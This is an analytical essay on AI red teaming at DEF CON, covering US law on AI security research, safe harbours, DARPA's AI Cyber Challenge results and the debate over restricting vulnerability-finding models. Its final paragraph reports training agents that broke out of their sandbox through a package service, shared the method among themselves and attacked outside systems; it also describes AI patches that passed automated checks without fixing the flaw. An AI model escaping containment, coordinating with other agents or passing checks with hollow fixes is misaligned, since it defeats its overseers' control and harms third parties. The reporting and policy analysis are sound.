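Part of the disagreement is over what "red teaming" means. CSET (2024) found that people discussing AI red teaming at DEF CON nearly always meant testing a language model with prompts. Most attendees from cybersecurity still took the term to mean breaking into networks. The two kinds of test require different skills, and neither can replace the other. A company could try thousands of hostile prompts on its chatbot and never notice that an intruder can copy the model from its servers. Either kind of test might satisfy a law that requires "red teaming" without defining it.

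Adam Shostack, a security specialist who wrote the Almanack's introduction, has a different doubt about Cattell's plan. If a researcher publishes a bug in Windows Server before Microsoft has fixed it, every company running that software is in more danger. For many uses of AI, a flaw affects only the company with the AI system, so there may be less reason to keep it secret. This seems right for a chatbot that invents court cases, but is less convincing for a jailbreak that works on a dozen companies' models.

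### The Policy track's sessions in 2024

GRT2 belonged to the AI Village, and there is very little public record of the Policy track's own AI sessions that year. In its notice for the Policy Village, DEF CON advertised speakers from several countries and workshops on future policy but named none of them. CISA (2024) announced a talk there by Aeva Black on Friday 9 August, but the subject was trust in open-source software. The track may well have held private discussions about AI.

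The involvement of people from the same circle is better documented at the US Copyright Office, which advises on exceptions to the ban on breaking digital locks. In 2023, more than a dozen DEF CON 31 attendees, filing as A Group of Hackers at DEF CON, asked the office to renew the exception for security research. On 14 August 2024, three days after DEF CON 32 ended, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council met the office to argue for a new exception for AI research. The council had co-hosted the Policy track's happy hour the year before. Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) also lists Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre, who represented academic researchers. Longpre is a co-author of *To Err is AI*.

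### What American law allows

Players at GRT2 had the developer's permission to attack its model, but a researcher who tests a commercial chatbot without permission has to consider two federal laws and a contract.

In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research, as CyberScoop reported. Looking for racial bias in a chatbot may not count as security research. HackerOne (2025), a company that runs bug bounties, told the White House that the policy did not explicitly cover AI red teaming for harms like this, so researchers still faced legal risk. The policy also applies only to federal prosecutors, and companies can still bring civil suits under the Act.

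Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking digital locks, including those on software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. Security researchers have one, and in the 2024 round supporters asked for another for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy, including tests for bias and other harmful output.

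The Librarian refused the proposed exemption in October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the federal agency that advises on these requests, had been willing to support an exemption. But Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office, attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their online platforms and suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The office also saw too little evidence that section 1201 had discouraged researchers, as HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains.

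In its reasoning, the Copyright Office gave AI red teamers a partial win by concluding that common prompt-based research methods do not violate section 1201. Most of what players did at DEF CON would therefore probably be safe under this law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that breaking encryption probably remains illegal for purposes other than security, such as looking for bias, even when a researcher could lawfully break the same encryption to look for a security hole.

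Perlmutter's remark about platforms points to the contract, which matters most in daily practice. AI companies' terms of use prohibit much of what a red teamer has to try, such as asking for dangerous or hateful material. A company that notices can stop the research by closing the account, without going to court.

### Safe harbours, and where they stand in 2026

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. Anyone looking for bomb-making instructions could claim to be a researcher, and the proposal deals with this partly by letting independent bodies such as universities vet applicants. Some companies already ran access programmes for researchers, but a company that picks its own testers can leave out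 its critics.

After GRT2, McGregor and colleagues endorsed legal protection for people who test AI models, even when the models' makers have no reporting programme. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, then combined this idea with flaw reporting. It proposed a standard report form, rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes with a safe harbour at AI companies, and a way to pass reports to every company affected. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Longpre compared AI firms to software makers that once did not want to hear about bugs.

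Most progress since then has been in reporting. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, a free website that they trace partly to the DEF CON test (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). A user answers as few as six questions and gets one report suitable for several developers and public databases. They estimate that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw without the site could take a day or more. The site is still a demonstration, and only a few organisations have agreed to receive reports directly.

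Legal protection still depends largely on each company's goodwill. In January 2026 HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research, modelled on its 2022 version for ordinary security research, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It gives companies ready-made wording to authorise good-faith testing. It protects researchers only if the company signs up, and it can't bind prosecutors. HackerOne had also urged the Justice Department to extend its 2022 policy to AI research, but the department had not done so by October 2025.

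The copyright process has started again. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the office plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a full review. It has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026, and opponents have until February 2027 to respond. The resulting exemptions will run from October 2027.

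## 2025 and 2026: AI that finds vulnerabilities, and who may use it

The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest at DEF CON that ran from 2023 to 2025, had AI look for faults in ordinary software and try to repair them without human help. It differed from the Generative Red Team events, where people looked for faults in AI models. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, organised the challenge with a sister agency for health.

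### DARPA's contest

Teams built "cyber reasoning systems", which combine language models with older tools for analysing code, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. At the semifinal in August 2024, during DEF CON 32, the systems found 22 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted and fixed 15 of them. Seven teams each won $2 million and a place in the final. DARPA (2024) reports more than 12,500 visits to the exhibition it built around the contest.

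In the 2025 final, the systems ran for about 143 hours, and their makers could not intervene. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that the organisers took real open-source programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark, and planted flaws modelled on old ones. Most of the planted flaws were newly written so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data.

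A system could earn up to two points for proving that a flaw existed, by supplying an input that made the program crash or misbehave, and up to six for a working repair, or patch. Both awards fell by up to half as the deadline approached. The organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs that all seven teams had found. They also deducted a few points for inaccurate work, so a team that was wrong half the time on a challenge lost about 6% of its score for it.

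The systems found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The semifinal rates were 37% and 25%. DARPA originally gave the total as 70, so some reports still have lower percentages for the final. DARPA also describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities identified, but 43 is 68% of all those planted. The systems fixed 80% of the flaws they found, up from 68% in the semifinal, so most of the year's progress was in finding flaws.

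DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task. The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be any successful submission, so one repaired flaw might count several times. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched, which is still cheap given that the teams were duplicating each other's work.

Team Atlanta, a group from universities and Samsung, won the first prize of $4 million with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up. Much of its lead came from its system continuing to run, while the systems in second and third place stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues think a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. They found that a fuzzer alone could discover 34 of the 63 planted flaws in laboratory conditions. The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer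 missed, often because a language model had analyzed the code and identified what kind of input would reach the flaw.

The systems also found real flaws, which nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 such flaws and 11 patches. All 11 patches were for Java programs, and the systems fixed none of the six real flaws in C, CyberScoop reported. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped run the contest, worked with two other organisations to report the flaws to the software's maintainers.

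### What cheap discovery does to disclosure

Coordinated disclosure assumes that flaws are scarce and that finding one takes effort. After someone reports a flaw, a maintainer has to reproduce it and then write, test and release a fix, which everyone who uses the software has to install. AI greatly speeds up finding flaws but hardly speeds up installing the fixes.

Suppose a volunteer maintains a small library, can handle four vulnerability reports a week and normally receives three. Someone runs an AI tool over the code and sends 60 reports in a day. The last of them will wait 15 weeks, longer than the 90 days many researchers allow before they publish. The backlog will take 60 weeks to clear, because three ordinary reports still arrive each week. Even if a third of the 60 are mistaken, the maintainer has to read them to find out.

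There is also less reason to keep a flaw secret. Keeping it quiet for three months makes sense if nobody else is likely to find it in that time, but two people who use similar tools on the same code may well find the same flaw. As a small example, maintainers had already found and patched one of the 18 real vulnerabilities in the final on their own.

To address this, DARPA had the machines write the repairs too, which is why patches earned so many points. This helps maintainers only if they can trust the patches. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the planted flaws, along with inputs that triggered them. Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected its patches for 20 of them. They rejected the other agent's patches for 26 of 57 flaws. Some patches stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions, without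 fixing the cause. Another stopped a crash in an image library but got the colours wrong at the edges.

The language models for this experiment cost about $340, while checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks. Both agents used a model from early 2025, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. The finalists mostly did better than these agents, though two had accuracy rates below a third. Even if wrong patches become rare, maintainers will still have to check every patch if they can't tell which ones are wrong.

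All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software, and DARPA and its partner added $1.4 million in prizes for using the technology in critical infrastructure. Volunteers may still struggle to run these systems. Zhang and colleagues point out that the systems ran on large cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while small projects need something that runs cheaply on a single machine.

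The shared system for disclosing vulnerabilities was already under strain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Critical Infrastructure, the CVE Program, K-12 Cyber, and Cyber Civil Defense* (2025) announced a panel at BSides Las Vegas on the CVE catalogue, which had faced funding problems and complaints about its accountability. Members of Congress had asked for an audit that June, and the European Union had set up its own database. If the catalogues begin to list different vulnerabilities, a hospital may have to check several of them to learn whether its software has known vulnerabilities.

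In August 2026, Dave Weston of Microsoft told the Black Hat conference that the number of flaws reported to the company was growing almost exponentially, according to *Postcards From Las Vegas* (Plaskett, 2026). Plaskett gives no figures, and more reports need not mean more real flaws. S&P Global's *Black Hat and DEF CON Security Conferences* (2026) describes a wider fear that flaws would be disclosed faster than they could be fixed, and links it to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities.

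### The Policy track in 2025

These are policy problems, and the Policy Department had advertised AI governance as a subject for DEF CON 33. In its announcement, DEF CON invited government representatives to discuss harmonising global standards and told hackers they could influence future regulation. The sessions with a public record covered other subjects. At one, on 9 August, state officials and researchers discussed protecting schools' computers as federal support became uncertain. Conference Intel's *Policy @ DEF CON 33* lists recorded talks on ships' communications and on the Canadian government's approach to secure software. AI may have come up in the roundtables, which leave much less of a public record.

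The track's crisis simulation was called Operation Horizon Veil. The unofficial site Policy @ DEF CON (2026) describes it only as global, so it isn't clear whether the scenario involved AI or what the players decided. The site gives more detail about the policy contest, in which players had to solve problems of governance, disclosure and crisis response within the limits of real institutions.

The track also started an annual Cyber Contingencies Survey, which asks experts what they expect from 14 geopolitical scenarios involving cybersecurity. It sent 52 invitations and received 21 answers, a respectable response rate of 40% but a very small sample. If half of the respondents thought a scenario likely, the margin of error would be

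$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{21}} \approx 0.21$$

so the true share among experts could be anywhere from 29% to 71%. Even that assumes a random sample, whereas the organisers chose whom to invite and the 31 people who didn't reply may think differently. The published data also divide respondents into tiers. In a tier of seven people, one answer moves the result by 14 percentage points.

The organisers hope to compare results from year to year, which will be difficult with so few respondents. If 10 of 21 experts expected an attack one year and 14 of 21 the next, the rise from 48% to 67% would look large but could easily be chance. The survey would be more useful if the same people answered every year, because it would then show how individual views changed. For now, it can show where a small group of informed people strongly agree and provide topics for a roundtable to debate.

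### Are red-teaming standards "performative"?

In February 2026, as world leaders met at the Munich Security Conference, DEF CON Franklin published its *Hackers' Almanack* on DEF CON 33. According to University of Chicago Harris (2026), it argues that global standards for AI red teaming "remain largely performative". The Almanack calls for globally trusted, non-governmental standards bodies to step in because industry has not.

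The press release supports this with demonstrations from the convention, in which AI agents found unknown vulnerabilities and researchers poisoned machine-learning libraries and cloned the voices of air traffic controllers. These demonstrations show that attacks are improving, but they are not evidence about red-teaming standards, because attackers could get better even if a standard were excellent. The release also does not name a standard that failed.

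Its claim that AI can outperform humans at hacking also needs some qualification for 2025, although models have become much stronger since then. Bozdemir's *DEF CON 33* summarises a main-stage talk by Keane Lucas of Anthropic, who had entered the company's model Claude in seven hacking contests. Claude finished in the top 3% of one of the easier ones and scored nothing in two elite ones, including DEF CON's own qualifier. In another talk that Bozdemir attended, AI agents testing a university network made their first successful attack in 18 minutes, compared with 45 for human testers, but missed flaws that an experienced person spotted on a hunch.

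Work by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, better supports the Almanack's complaint. At the AI Village in 2025, Jessica Ji and Evelyn Yee listed the choices behind any red-teaming exercise, such as which attacker the testers imitate, how skilled the testers are, how long they have and whether the model's filters are on. Bozdemir reports that two exercises with the same name can have almost nothing else in common. A regulator therefore learns very little from a company's announcement that it has "red-teamed" a model.

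Ji returned to the AI Village in August 2026 with Colin Shea-Blymyer, who had won a prize at GRT2. Their poster was called "Improving AI Red-Teaming by Improving Red-Teaming Reports". Common reporting is a more modest aim than a common standard, and probably an easier one, because developers could keep testing in different ways as long as they published enough for outsiders to see what they had done.

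It is less obvious that the standards should come from outside government. A standards body outside government might keep the trust of countries suspicious of Washington or Beijing, and it would survive a change of president, unlike the reporting rules in Biden's executive order. But it could not make a company comply, and it would need money and technical staff, which the AI companies are best placed to provide. Jake Braun, who co-founded DEF CON Franklin, has since discussed a solution involving several kinds of organisation in an interview with Forcepoint, a security company. Unless governments or large customers insist on the standard, companies could adopt it for show, which is the behaviour the Almanack complains about.

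### 2026: who should have the strongest models

For DEF CON 34, the Policy track chose the theme "Agency", meaning people's control over the technology that competes for their attention. It accepted talks, panels and interactive sessions of 25, 50 or 80 minutes. One confirmed session, an EFF workshop on advocacy on 9 August, was not about AI. *From Black Hat to DEF CON*, a post by the security company Huntress, mentions Policy Village panels with people from frontier AI labs but does not name the panels, speakers or labs. It says that discussions of AI safety and policy drew crowds. Huntress staff kept hearing people ask who is responsible when an AI system goes wrong, but the post does not say whether this came up in those panels.

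The AI Village's keynote panel is much better documented. The panelists on Friday 7 August were Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and author; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief; and Heather Adkins, who leads security engineering at Google. Emanuel Gawrieh, who works at Google and co-chairs the village, moderated. AI Village's *Navigating the future of Dual-Use AI at DEFCON 34* (2026) described a planned discussion of how companies measure a model's abilities before release and how each way of releasing it affects security. The announcement came out before the panel, so it doesn't include the speakers' answers. Three of the four participants worked for companies that make such decisions, and none represented the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

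A model that finds vulnerabilities is one of the clearest examples of "dual-use" technology, meaning technology useful to both attackers and defenders. In its programme, AI Village asked whether restricting such models protects defenders or gives attackers the advantage.

The argument for restricting access is that flaws take longer to repair than to exploit. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to fix every serious one and then persuade thousands of organisations to install the update. If everyone gets a powerful model on the same day, attackers can exploit the flaws it finds before defenders have patched them. Giving defenders the model first lets them find and fix the worst flaws before others start looking. The AI Cyber Challenge partly supports this argument, since its systems found more flaws than they fixed, and human reviewers had to catch many bad patches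 in the experiment that followed.

Opponents reply that attackers will get similar tools anyway, so a restriction mostly affects people who obey it. DARPA's contest also supports their argument, because the government arranged for the finalists' systems to be published where anyone, including attackers, can download them. At Black Hat in 2026, two NVIDIA researchers presented a method of attacking AI agents with a modified open-source model, which they advertised as private and "frontier grade". A list of approved users will also tend to favour large companies. The volunteer with 60 reports in the queue may need the model more than a bank does, but is less likely to get it.

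Much of the disagreement is about timing. A six-month restriction is valuable if the maintainers of important software have the model during that time and the money to act on what it finds, but it achieves very little if attackers have an equivalent within weeks or hospitals take a year to install the fixes. It also protects only against capabilities that existing tools lack. A short head start for defenders is therefore easier to justify than a permanent ban, provided that maintainers of widely used free software are among the first to get access.

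A company could give defenders such a head start by selling everyone a version with strong safeguards and letting vetted security organisations apply for one with fewer. A DEF CON 34 talk by Curt Barnard was billed as an account of how Anthropic handles the divide between offence and defence. Another, by Jeff Crume, compared Mythos with SATAN, a free program from 1995 that scanned networks for known weaknesses. SATAN's release caused a similar argument about whether it would help administrators or intruders more.

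Restricting which customers may use a model doesn't prevent accidents at the company that built it. A talk at Black Hat that week covered an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Plaskett, the agents were in training and had no direct access to the internet. When they got stuck on a task, they got online by exploiting a weakness in the service that supplied them with software packages, and shared the method on a message board they had made. They then attacked outside systems to look for answers to the task. One agent recognised that this was out of bounds but apparently carried on because other agents were doing it.
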